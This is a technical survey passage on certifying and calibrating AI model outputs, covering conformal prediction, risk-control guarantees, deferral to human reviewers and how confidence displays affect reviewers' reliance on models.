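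The other reason is sample size. With 20 candidate thresholds and a 10% budget, a threshold that accepts all 200 questions passes only if there are eight errors or fewer (4%). The most accurate model in the study was wrong on 8.2% of the ARC-Challenge test questions, so it had almost no chance of passing even though it was within the budget. Gemma3-12B was wrong on 10.8% of them and still got no certificate with a 20% budget, presumably because it did worse on the calibration questions than on the test questions. A missing certificate therefore means the evidence was insufficient, and the policy may still be within its budget.

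The study is good evidence that confidence stated by models of this size is too weak a signal to select reliable answers on these tests. It doesn't show the same for leading models, since it tested none larger than 14 billion parameters. Some stronger models would clearly do better. Freyer and colleagues fixed their cutoff of 0.90 in advance, so Jev's 15 errors in 877 answers give an upper limit of about 2.6% on its error rate. That would certify a maximum error rate of 3% for similar medical examination questions, although Jev may have seen some of these public questions in training.

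Results on harder tasks are less encouraging. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested flagship models from six companies on questions whose answers were scattered through a folder of financial documents, and reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Even for a leading model, the owner needs a certificate for each kind of task, because thresholds can fail under distribution shift, as Shen's did when those from one test were applied to the other.

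### Trust or Escalate

Escalating to a stronger model can recover some cases that a weak model can't handle. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies certification to a chain of models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The cheapest model judges first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to a stronger model, and if the last model is also unsure, the system gives no verdict. The system guarantees that its verdicts agree with the human majority at a rate the user sets, such as 90%.

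The judges' raw confidence was a poor signal, so Jung and colleagues built a better one. They show the model a few past choices by one human annotator, ask it to predict that person's verdict, and repeat this for up to five annotators. The confidence is the average probability the model gives to the winning verdict. For GPT-4-turbo on one dataset, this method raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72 and reduced the ECE from 0.217 to 0.095.

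Fixed-sequence testing sets each judge's threshold using only the calibration cases that earlier judges left undecided. With three judges, each test uses $\delta/3$, so the chance that any judge exceeds the allowed disagreement rate is at most $\delta$. The whole chain's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chain therefore stays within the allowed rate for the calibration set the user has, whereas conformal risk control limits the error only on average over possible calibration sets.

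To test the guarantee, Jung and colleagues split their data at random 1,000 times, with 500 calibration cases each time and $\delta = 0.1$. The table gives the share of runs in which agreement reached the target.

| Method | Summaries, target 90% | Chatbot answers, target 85% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 42.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration set | 47.5% | 54.4% |
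| Certified chain of three models | 90.8% | 91.0% |

The middle row shows why the upper limit is necessary. A threshold that just meets the target on the calibration set has about an even chance of missing it on new cases. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) later found that GPT-4 never met an 85% target on two other datasets when its threshold was set to 85%.

For chatbot answers, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the certified chain's verdicts. But with five simulated annotators, the chain cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one simulated annotator and a target of 80%, it cost about a fifth as much. The chain left 37% of the chatbot pairs without a verdict at the 85% target, and 44% of the summaries at 90%, so people would still have to judge those. People agreed with each other less often on the pairs without a verdict, which suggests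 that many of them have no clear right answer.

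## Using conformal methods, and knowing what they promise

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability the user chooses. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. A certificate tests a threshold someone has already picked, whereas a conformal method computes the threshold from the labelled cases. Conformal methods work with any model and any confidence signal, but their guarantees are easy to misread. A policy can satisfy one while most of the answers it accepts are wrong.

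### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe. With $n = 199$ labelled cases and a tolerated miss rate of $\alpha = 0.1$, it works like this:

1. Give each labelled case a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
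2. Sort the 199 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 200 \times 0.9 \rceil = 180$ and take the 180th smallest score as the cutoff.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

In the constructed claims case, suppose the model gives a probability to each of three decisions (pay in full, pay in part or refuse) and the 180th smallest score is 0.85. The set then contains every decision with a probability of at least 0.15. A claim with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 gets a set containing "pay in full" and "pay in part". A claim with 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 gets only "pay in full".

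The guarantee requires only that the new case and the 199 others be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling all 200 wouldn't change their joint distribution. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200 (ignoring ties). It is within the cutoff exactly when its rank is 180 or lower, so the set contains the right answer with probability $180/200 = 0.9$. The argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. Even if the scores were random noise, the sets would contain the right answer 90% of the time, but they would be too large to be useful.

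The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. An overseer has only one calibration set, and its long-run coverage follows a Beta(180, 20) distribution, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.02. Coverage usually lies between 86% and 94%, and it is below 90% for nearly half of calibration sets. An overseer who wants at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence can use the 187th smallest score instead of the 180th. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

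### Conformal risk control

A missed answer is only one kind of loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any bounded loss that never increases as the rule becomes stricter. For a loss of 0 or 1, the rule is to use the most permissive threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{errors} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

One loss for a deferral policy is 1 when it accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold may remove accepted errors but can't add any, so this loss is monotone. In the constructed claims case, the insurer had 400 labelled claims and a 5% budget. A threshold of 0.92 accepted nine wrong drafts and passes, since $(9+1)/(400+1) \approx 2.5\%$. A threshold of 0.70 accepted 33 and fails, since $(33+1)/(400+1) \approx 8.5\%$.

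The proof shows why the formula includes an extra error. Suppose we could pool the new case with the $n$ calibration cases and choose the most permissive threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ is at most $\alpha$. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most $\alpha$. We can't compute the pooled threshold because the new case has no label yet. The rule therefore counts the new case as an error, the worst possibility, which gives a threshold at least as strict. Since a stricter threshold never increases the loss, the expected loss is still at most $\alpha$.

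When the loss is a missed answer, this rule gives the same cutoff as split conformal prediction, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also states. With 199 cases and a 10% error limit, the rule allows 19 errors, and split conformal prediction sets its cutoff at the 180th smallest score, which leaves exactly 19 scores above it.

The loss can also be a fraction. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, with the loss defined as the share of polyp pixels it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the expected loss, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, just under the limit.

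### Four guarantees that sound alike

Four different guarantees can all sound like "at most 10% errors". The last column gives the number of errors each one allows, on average.

| Guarantee | Formula | Meaning at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average set coverage | $P(\text{right answer in set}) \ge 1-\alpha$ | At most 100 of 1,000 sets miss the right answer |
| Coverage within a group | $P(\text{right answer in set} \mid \text{group}) \ge 1-\alpha$ | At most 10 of every 100 sets miss it in each group |
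| Joint bound | $P(\text{accepted and wrong}) \le \alpha$ | At most 100 accepted errors per 1,000 cases, however few the policy accepts |
| Selective risk bound | $P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) \le \alpha$ | At most 10 errors per 100 accepted cases |

Conformal risk control, applied to the claims above, gives the joint bound. Dividing that bound by the acceptance rate gives a bound on selective risk. If a policy accepts 20% of cases under a 5% joint bound, up to $0.05/0.20 = 25\%$ of the accepted cases can be wrong.

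Set coverage also doesn't guarantee accuracy among the cases a policy accepts. Suppose prediction sets have 90% coverage, half of them contain a single answer, and the policy accepts only those. All of the misses could be among the single answers, because larger sets are more likely to contain the right one. One in five accepted answers would then be wrong. To detect this, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes.

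The paper also gives an extreme example of the gap between average and group coverage. If a group with 90% of the people always gets a set containing the right answer and the other 10% never do, average coverage is still 90%.

The study *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* reports a policy that met a joint bound and was still useless. Its classifier sorted tweets into three kinds of sentiment and was trained without any labelled Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. With a threshold set on other languages, it labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets automatically and got only 33.8% of those right, about what guessing would achieve. Wrong automatic labels therefore made up about 6% of all Oromo tweets, which is within the 10% joint bound even though two-thirds of the accepted labels were wrong.

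Methods with the same name can provide different guarantees. Some recent papers use "conformal risk control" for a bound on selective risk that holds with probability $1-\delta$, whereas the original method bounds an expected loss and has no $\delta$. A contract should therefore state the formula for the guarantee.

### Why selective risk is harder to control

Selective risk can rise when the threshold rises. Suppose a policy accepts ten answers, and the only wrong one has the third-lowest confidence. The error rate is 10%. Raising the threshold to exclude the two least confident answers, both right, increases the error rate to $1/8 = 12.5\%$. Raising the threshold a little more excludes the wrong answer too, and the error rate drops to zero.

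A standard way to work with selective risk is to score each case as follows:

$$L = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha & \text{accepted and wrong} \\ -\alpha & \text{accepted and right} \\ 0 & \text{deferred} \end{cases}$$

If the policy accepts some cases, its selective risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the expected value of $L$ is at most zero. But deferring a right answer increases $L$ and deferring a wrong one decreases it, so $L$ is not monotone and the last step of the conformal proof fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that, for some non-monotone losses, the expected loss under their rule can be almost as large as the maximum possible loss.

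The Clopper-Pearson certificates described earlier avoid the problem by testing thresholds one at a time. Newer methods are designed to accept more cases than those certificates allow.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, compute the average of $L$ at every threshold and replace each average with the highest one found at that or any stricter threshold. This prevents a chance dip in the average from producing a threshold that is too permissive. They then add a correction of $(1-\alpha)/(n+1)$ and use the most permissive threshold at which the total is at most zero. The guarantee holds only as the number of calibration cases grows without limit.

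With a 15% risk budget, they report accepting 46.2% of answers on a test of conversational questions and 58.7% on medical multiple-choice questions. Both figures are about seven percentage points higher than with Clopper-Pearson limits. However, selective risk exceeded the budget in 12.5% and 8% of random splits, compared with 2.5% and 1.5% for Clopper-Pearson.

However, the published formula doesn't seem able to produce these results. If the policy accepts only the single most confident answer, the average of $L$ is at best $-0.15/n$, and the correction adds about $0.85/n$. The total is positive, and it stays positive at every lower threshold because the method carries the highest average forward. The formula therefore accepts nothing unless at least six right answers tie for the highest confidence. Lin and Dong presumably ran a looser version, so anyone using the method should test it first.

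Another approach is to measure how much the chosen threshold depends on any single calibration case. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, studies the lowest threshold that meets the budget on the calibration set. Let $K$ be the largest number of places that this threshold moves in the confidence ranking when someone removes one case, and let $A$ be the acceptance rate. Then

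$$\text{selective risk} \le \alpha + \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{(n+1)\,A}.$$

The published version omits $A$, but the definition of the loss requires it. With 999 calibration cases, a 10% budget, an average $K$ of 5 and half of all cases accepted, the limit is 11.8%. A signal that ranks answers well keeps $K$ small, because the error rate crosses the budget sharply. If the error rate stays close to the budget over a long stretch of the ranking, removing one case can move the threshold far. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves part of the budget to guard against this instability.

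A short list of candidate thresholds is also safer than a long one. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) prove in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* that with $m$ candidates and $n$ cases, the expected loss can exceed the target by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. For 100 candidates and 1,000 cases, this is about 0.07 before any constant factor, which is larger than many loss budgets.

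### SCoRE and e-values

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, use a different method, called SCoRE, that bounds the loss in finite samples and also works for graded losses, such as the distance between a drafted medical report and an expert's. For each new case it computes an e-value $e \ge 0$ from the calibration data, constructed so that

$$\mathbb{E}[L\,e] \le 1,$$

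where $L$ now stands for the loss from trusting the model on that case, between 0 and 1. The policy accepts the case if $e \ge 1/\alpha$. Whenever it accepts, $L \le \alpha L e$, so the expected loss from accepted cases is at most $\alpha$. This is a joint bound.

SCoRE controls the loss per accepted case by processing a batch of $m$ new cases together. The standard procedure for e-values accepts $k$ of them if each has an e-value of at least $m/(\alpha k)$. For example, to accept 40 claims from a batch of 100 with $\alpha = 0.05$, each of the 40 needs an e-value of at least 50. The average loss among accepted cases is then at most $\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_j L_j e_j$, which has an expected value of at most $\alpha$. This argument doesn't require the loss to be monotone in a threshold.

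Bai and Jin recommend the joint bound for an overseer with a fixed limit on total errors, since a 5% bound on 10,000 cases limits the expected number of accepted errors to 500. The bound per accepted case suits an overseer who wants to accept only low-risk cases.

The bound per accepted case is still an average over batches, and a batch with no accepted cases counts as having an error rate of zero. A policy could accept nothing in nine batches out of ten, get half of its accepted cases wrong in the tenth, and still average 5%. If each batch contains a single case, the bound equals the joint bound, so an insurer that decides each claim as it arrives gains nothing from it and should use a certificate or collect claims into large batches.

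SCoRE also doesn't guarantee that the policy will accept a useful number of cases. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) raises this objection and certifies a minimum acceptance rate along with the selective risk.

### Separate thresholds for groups

The simplest way to guarantee coverage within each group is to run split conformal prediction separately on each group's labelled cases. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* did this for news articles in 16 languages and tweets in 14, with a 90% coverage target. Its policy was to label a text automatically when the text's prediction set contained exactly one label.

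A single threshold for all the news articles gave 90.2% coverage overall but only 77.5% for Somali. The policy automatically labelled 90.5% of Somali articles and got about a fifth of those labels wrong, so nearly 19% of all Somali articles received a wrong automatic label, almost twice the 10% budget. A separate threshold for Somali met the coverage target, and 94.4% of the automatic labels were right, but the share of Somali articles sent to people rose from 9.5% to 42.9%.

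Separate thresholds don't necessarily increase total review. The share of news articles deferred rose from 6.6% to 10.1%, but the share of tweets deferred fell slightly, from 59.4% to 58.4%, as reviews moved to the languages that needed them. The threshold for Oromo deferred 96.8% of tweets, which is reasonable for a language the model can't read.

Each group needs its own labels, though not very many. With 20 labels per language, coverage was right on average but had a standard deviation of six percentage points. With 200, the standard deviation was two points.

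*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of having many small groups by arranging groups in a tree, with all questions at the top and narrower categories, such as hard questions on one subject, further down. Each category gets its own Clopper-Pearson limit, with $\delta$ divided by the number of categories. A question goes first to its narrowest certified category. If the model's confidence doesn't meet that category's threshold, the question goes to the next broader one. If no category accepts it, the policy abstains.

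The broader categories therefore receive only what the narrower ones leave over, which tends to be harder, so Salem and colleagues calibrate each threshold on these leftovers. When the mix of groups changed, a single global threshold exceeded the risk budget in up to 47% of trials. On school science questions, the hierarchy had no violations in 500 trials for the two more accurate of the three models tested, but it answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions. On a harder test, one of those two models abstained on everything and the other still exceeded the risk budget.

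The guarantee covers only the questions that each category decides. A hard question that fails its own group's threshold can still pass a broader one, so the group as a whole could have a higher error rate than the budget allows. An overseer who needs a strict limit for every group should turn off the fallback to broader thresholds.

### Filtering long answers

A long answer may contain one false statement among many true ones, so accepting or rejecting the whole answer is wasteful. Conformal filtering removes the doubtful statements and keeps the rest. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) splits each answer into short statements that can be checked separately and gives each one an uncertainty score.

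Suppose a calibration answer has five statements with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.7, and the fourth is the first false one. A filter leaves only true statements if its cutoff is below 0.5, so this answer's safe limit is 0.5. Repeating this for 199 answers gives 199 safe limits. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the method takes the 180th largest limit as the cutoff for new answers. By the same ranking argument as before, at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no false statement.

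This is a strong guarantee, because a single false statement makes the whole answer count as a failure. However, an empty answer counts as a success, so a method with a poor uncertainty score can meet the target by deleting nearly everything. An overseer should also measure how much text survives. The guarantee also depends on GPT-4o's labels of which statements were true, because mistakes in them would carry over into the cutoff.

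A single cutoff treats topics unequally. When Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated one on answers about inventions and landmarks together, it reached the overall target but was too strict for inventions and too lenient for landmarks. They then trained a small network to predict from the prompt how strict the cutoff should be, and divided the uncertainty scores by its prediction before calibrating. This brought coverage much closer to the target in both categories. The formal guarantee still holds only on average over all prompts.

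### Blocking a phone agent's actions

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to AI agents that operate phones. Before each tap, swipe or text entry, a trained model scores the action's risk, given the user's goal and the current screen. The phone carries out the action if the score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider or stop.

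The loss is 1 when the phone carries out a harmful action, so lowering the risk threshold can only reduce the loss, and the conformal rule applies. The rule gives a joint bound on harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. The paper says a 1% budget means that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but that would be a selective risk bound. If the phone carries out only half of the proposed actions, the formula allows 2% of the executed actions to be harmful.

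On 150 tasks designed to invite harm, CORA had a harm rate of 4.37% and the unguarded agent AutoGLM had a rate of 3.58%. These tasks came from a different source than the calibration data, so the conformal guarantee didn't apply to them. CORA was much better at judging when to intervene, with an F1 of 85% compared with AutoGLM's 40%. But on this evidence, an overseer who cares mainly about harmful actions has little reason to prefer CORA.

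### The abstention floor

No calibration method can make an inaccurate model meet a strict budget without deferring cases. Let $\mu$ be the model's error rate on all cases, $A$ the acceptance rate and $R$ the selective risk. Every error is in either an accepted or a deferred case, and at worst every deferred case is an error, so

$$\mu \le A R + (1-A).$$

If the policy meets its budget, $R \le \alpha$. Substituting this and solving for the share of deferred cases gives

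$$1 - A \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes a 72-billion-parameter model that extracts names from news text with a 24% error rate. To keep the error rate among accepted cases to 10%, it must defer at least $0.14/0.90 \approx 15.6\%$ of cases. In a batch of 1,000 with 240 errors, deferring 156 of the errors leaves 84 among 844 accepted cases, or about 10%.

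A policy reaches this floor only if the model is wrong on every case it defers, and real confidence signals don't rank cases that well. In the constructed claims case, the error rate is 8.2% and the budget is 5%, so the floor is about 3.4%. With its three confidence levels, the insurer could accept at most 8,720 of 10,000 claims and had to defer the other 12.8%.

A joint budget has a slightly lower floor, $\mu - \alpha$, or 14% in Kotte's example. Either calculation needs only an estimate of the error rate, so an owner can do it before paying for a full calibration set.

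### What Kotte could certify

Kotte tested certification on six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using tasks that involved extracting names, filling in JSON records, answering questions and classifying text. Each of the 716 configurations combined a model, a dataset, a confidence signal and a risk budget of up to 20%. Each certificate bounded selective risk with a 10% failure probability.

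Three ways of computing the upper limit gave different numbers of certificates. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how much the losses vary, certified 51 configurations (7.1%). Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for this variation, certified 72 (10.1%). A method based on betting certified 80 (11.2%). In the betting method, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that losses will average less than the budget. If the true risk is above the budget, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten units, so reaching ten units is evidence that the threshold is safe.

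In the main run, no certified configuration exceeded its budget on the test data. Across five random splits, the betting method had one violation in 409 certificates.

Most of the method's 80 certificates were for easy tasks. It certified 72 of the 88 configurations in which losses varied little from case to case, but only eight of the other 628. Models filled in structured records with an average loss of about 3%, so they could often meet the budget without deferring anything. On one set of factual questions, the average error rate was 80%, and no configuration could be certified even with a 20% budget. When Kotte relaxed the budget to 40%, the best method certified 28% of configurations for extracting names, 13% for answering questions and 19% for classifying text.

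Kotte attributes the low numbers mainly to the abstention floor. However, a high error rate only forces a policy to defer more cases, and doesn't by itself prevent certification. The order of testing probably contributed too. Kotte used fixed-sequence testing, which ends at the first failure, and started with the strictest threshold that accepted at least 20 cases. Even with no errors in 20 cases, Hoeffding's upper limit on the error rate is 27%, above even the 20% budget. A 5% budget would require about 600 accepted cases without an error under Hoeffding's inequality, but only 45 under the exact binomial limit, which applies when each answer is simply right or wrong. The 716 results therefore probably understate what could be certified for these models, and stronger models with lower error rates would have lower floors.

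### Choosing a set, a threshold or a probability

A set is most useful when the overseer can do something with several possible answers. If the set for a claim in the constructed case contains "pay in full" and "pay in part", a reviewer can focus on the amount. A program can also act on a set if every answer in it leads to the same next step, such as asking for a repair invoice. Sets are less useful when they often contain every option, or when the output is free text with no list of alternatives.

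A threshold is simpler for a system that must either accept an output or pass it on. The owner should use a joint bound if the total number of errors matters most, for example because the insurer has set aside money for a certain number of wrong payments a month. If someone will rely on each accepted answer, the owner needs a bound on selective risk and should expect to label or defer more cases.

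A probability is more useful than a conformal set when the cost of an error varies from case to case. If a mistake would cost 5,000 instead of 50, the insurer's threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.999. A conformal set can't support both decisions, because drafts with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9995 would both produce a single-answer set. But none of the four guarantees ensures that the probability is calibrated near those thresholds.

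## Giving confidence to human reviewers

Certificates and conformal bounds cover the cases that a policy accepts. The other cases go to people, and a confidence report can affect their work in two ways. Software can use the number for routing, so that people get only the cases where the model is unsure. The interface can also display the number to help people decide how far to trust the model's answer. An owner can do one without the other, so a reviewer may get a case because the model's confidence was 0.6 without being shown that number.

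### Routing sentences to fact-checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses at Google DeepMind. The task was to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from replies to real users, and trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels. An AI rater based on Gemini 1.5 Pro split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the rater 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. They used the share of remaining runs that agreed with the majority as the rater's confidence, which was fairly well calibrated.

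The AI's verdict was right for 87.7% of sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

If $d$ is the share of cases routed to people, and $h_d$ and $m_d$ are the accuracy of the people and the model on those cases, then

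$$\text{gain from routing} = d\,(h_d - m_d).$$

Here the gain is $0.146 \times (0.713 - 0.605) \approx 0.016$. The owner can get $m_d$ from calibrated confidence, but not $h_d$. Routing helps only where people are more accurate than the model on the routed cases, so the owner has to measure the accuracy of both on those cases. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute, since these raters were less accurate than the AI on the whole set but more accurate on the routed cases.

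The 89.3% is probably a little too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested it on. Routing also left about 125 of the AI's 236 errors in the accepted sentences, which no person would check.

### When people do worse on the routed cases

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing questions between an AI and people, using 1,586 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and routing raised this to only 69.3%. Only 8.9% of questions were ones the AI got wrong and people got right, so even perfect routing could have added only about nine percentage points. The model's confidence didn't identify those questions, because it was similar for right and wrong answers.

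On the questions where the model was least confident, unaided people were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%. Deferring all of these questions to people would therefore have lowered accuracy. The participants were members of the public, and some of the questions were at graduate level, so experts might have outperformed the model. *READY or Not* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

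### Over-reliance on labels and confidence

Jain and colleagues next had ten groups of raters judge the uncertain sentences. Nine groups each got a different form of AI help, and the tenth got none, for comparison. The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | AI was right | AI was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
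| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.) Verdicts helped most when they were right and did the most harm when they were wrong. Only the quotations helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. Quotations can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

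Adding a confidence figure to the verdicts and reasoning didn't eliminate over-reliance. The display gave a word and a rounded percentage, such as "low (65%)", and for these sentences the percentage was never much above 62%. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw this display still did significantly worse than unaided raters. Verdicts shown without reasoning caused significant over-reliance only when they came with a confidence figure. This is only weak evidence that the figure did harm, since the effect was almost as large in at least one condition where it wasn't significant. Every version included a warning that the AI could be wrong. Offering raters double pay for high accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance either.

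Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people the model's two most likely answers with explanations. Accuracy on the least confident questions rose to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's answer was right, but where it was wrong the gain was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

To measure the effect on the whole system, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with search results and quotations. The majority vote was right for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. But earlier participants could join again, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

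A later round supports that suspicion. Unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Overall accuracy was 90.3% with routing to unaided raters and 90.5% with routing to raters who saw quotations, so the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters everything, including verdicts and confidence, reduced their individual accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An interface that helps new reviewers can therefore make the same people less accurate a few months later.

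### Telling reviewers that the model deferred

The message shown with a routed case can also affect how accurately people judge it. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed people wildlife camera photographs on which a model had deferred and asked whether each contained an animal. People were most accurate when the screen said that the model had deferred but hid its prediction. The researchers had chosen photographs so that the prediction was right only half the time, which made it useless as advice.

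In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) had 259 clinicians read case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure and decide whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For the diagnoses where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Seeing the wrong predictions reduced this to 50%. Replacing them with the message "the model defers to you" recovered part of the loss, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they did without any AI.

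The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral didn't mean the condition was absent. Some may still have read a deferral as a sign of absence, particularly when it appeared next to other diagnoses that the AI had scored. The wildlife study had only one prediction to hide. An owner should therefore count each type of error separately when testing a deferral message. An insurer, for example, might find that total errors fall while wrong refusals rise.

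### Human-aligned calibration

Reviewers combine the model's confidence with their own. In a puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had the least confidence in their own and 35.9% of the time when they had the most. This is sensible, but it can lead to poor decisions even when the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

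*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that a rational reviewer's policy is monotone, meaning that a reviewer who would approve a draft would also approve it if either their own confidence or the model's were higher. The paper proves that for some calibrated models, every monotone policy is worse than the best possible policy.

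In a variation on the constructed claims case, suppose reviewers can either approve a draft or order a full investigation that costs 20, and approving a wrong draft still costs 50. Approving is then better when the draft has more than a 60% chance of being right.

| Model's confidence | Reviewer's own view | Claims | Right drafts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Doubtful | 40 | 28 | 0.70 |
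| 0.8 | Satisfied | 60 | 52 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | Doubtful | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | Satisfied | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |

The model is calibrated: 80 of 100 drafts are right when it reports 0.8, and 90 of 100 are right when it reports 0.9. At 0.8, the reviewer's doubts may come from the same untidy paperwork that lowered the model's confidence. At 0.9, a doubtful reviewer has often noticed something the model missed. The cheapest policy investigates only the 20 claims that the reviewer doubts at 0.9, and costs 1,400. Few reviewers would think of this policy, because it trusts the model less when the model is more confident. The best monotone policy, meaning one that never trusts the model less as its confidence rises, is to approve everything, which costs 1,500.

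Human alignment requires that the chance of being right never falls when the model's confidence, the reviewer's confidence or both rise. The largest violation is the maximum alignment error,

$$\max_{h \le h',\; b \le b'} \big[P(\text{right} \mid b, h) - P(\text{right} \mid b', h')\big],$$

where $b$ is the model's confidence and $h$ the reviewer's. In the table it is $0.70 - 0.50 = 0.20$.

The remedy is multicalibration, with cases grouped by the reviewer's confidence. A doubtful reviewer would see 0.70 or 0.50 in place of 0.8 or 0.9, and a satisfied one would see 0.87 or 1.00. The simple rule of approving above 0.6 then costs 1,400. These numbers are still calibrated, and more specific than the old ones. But the reviewer has to record a view before seeing the model's number, and the owner needs labelled cases for each level of reviewer confidence.

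The evidence for a practical benefit is modest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found, in existing data from four tasks, that people with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only on the best-aligned task. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so the researchers ran an experiment with 703 people (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the color of a card drawn from the pile, and could revise their guess after seeing a calibrated AI's confidence.

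When a first guess was wrong, participants in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But the researchers had varied alignment by changing which cards people saw, which also changed what they knew. A cleaner comparison kept the cards the same and realigned only the AI's number, which improved the results by about two percentage points.

### The case for uncalibrated advice

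Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately exaggerated the confidence of the advice they gave people. Participants answered questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes, then saw the advice and could change their answers. They did so only about half the time, even though the advice was usually better than their own first answer. The researchers modelled this behavior and used the model to choose how to adjust the confidence to improve the final answers. Exaggerating the confidence raised British participants' final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities.

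The result depends on whether the AI or the person is more accurate. The advice on paintings was right 90% of the time and unaided people 64%, so almost anything that made people follow the advice more would have helped. On the 280 sentences that Google DeepMind routed to people, the AI was less accurate than they were, so making them follow it more would have increased errors. Routing tends to select cases where the AI is the less accurate of the two.

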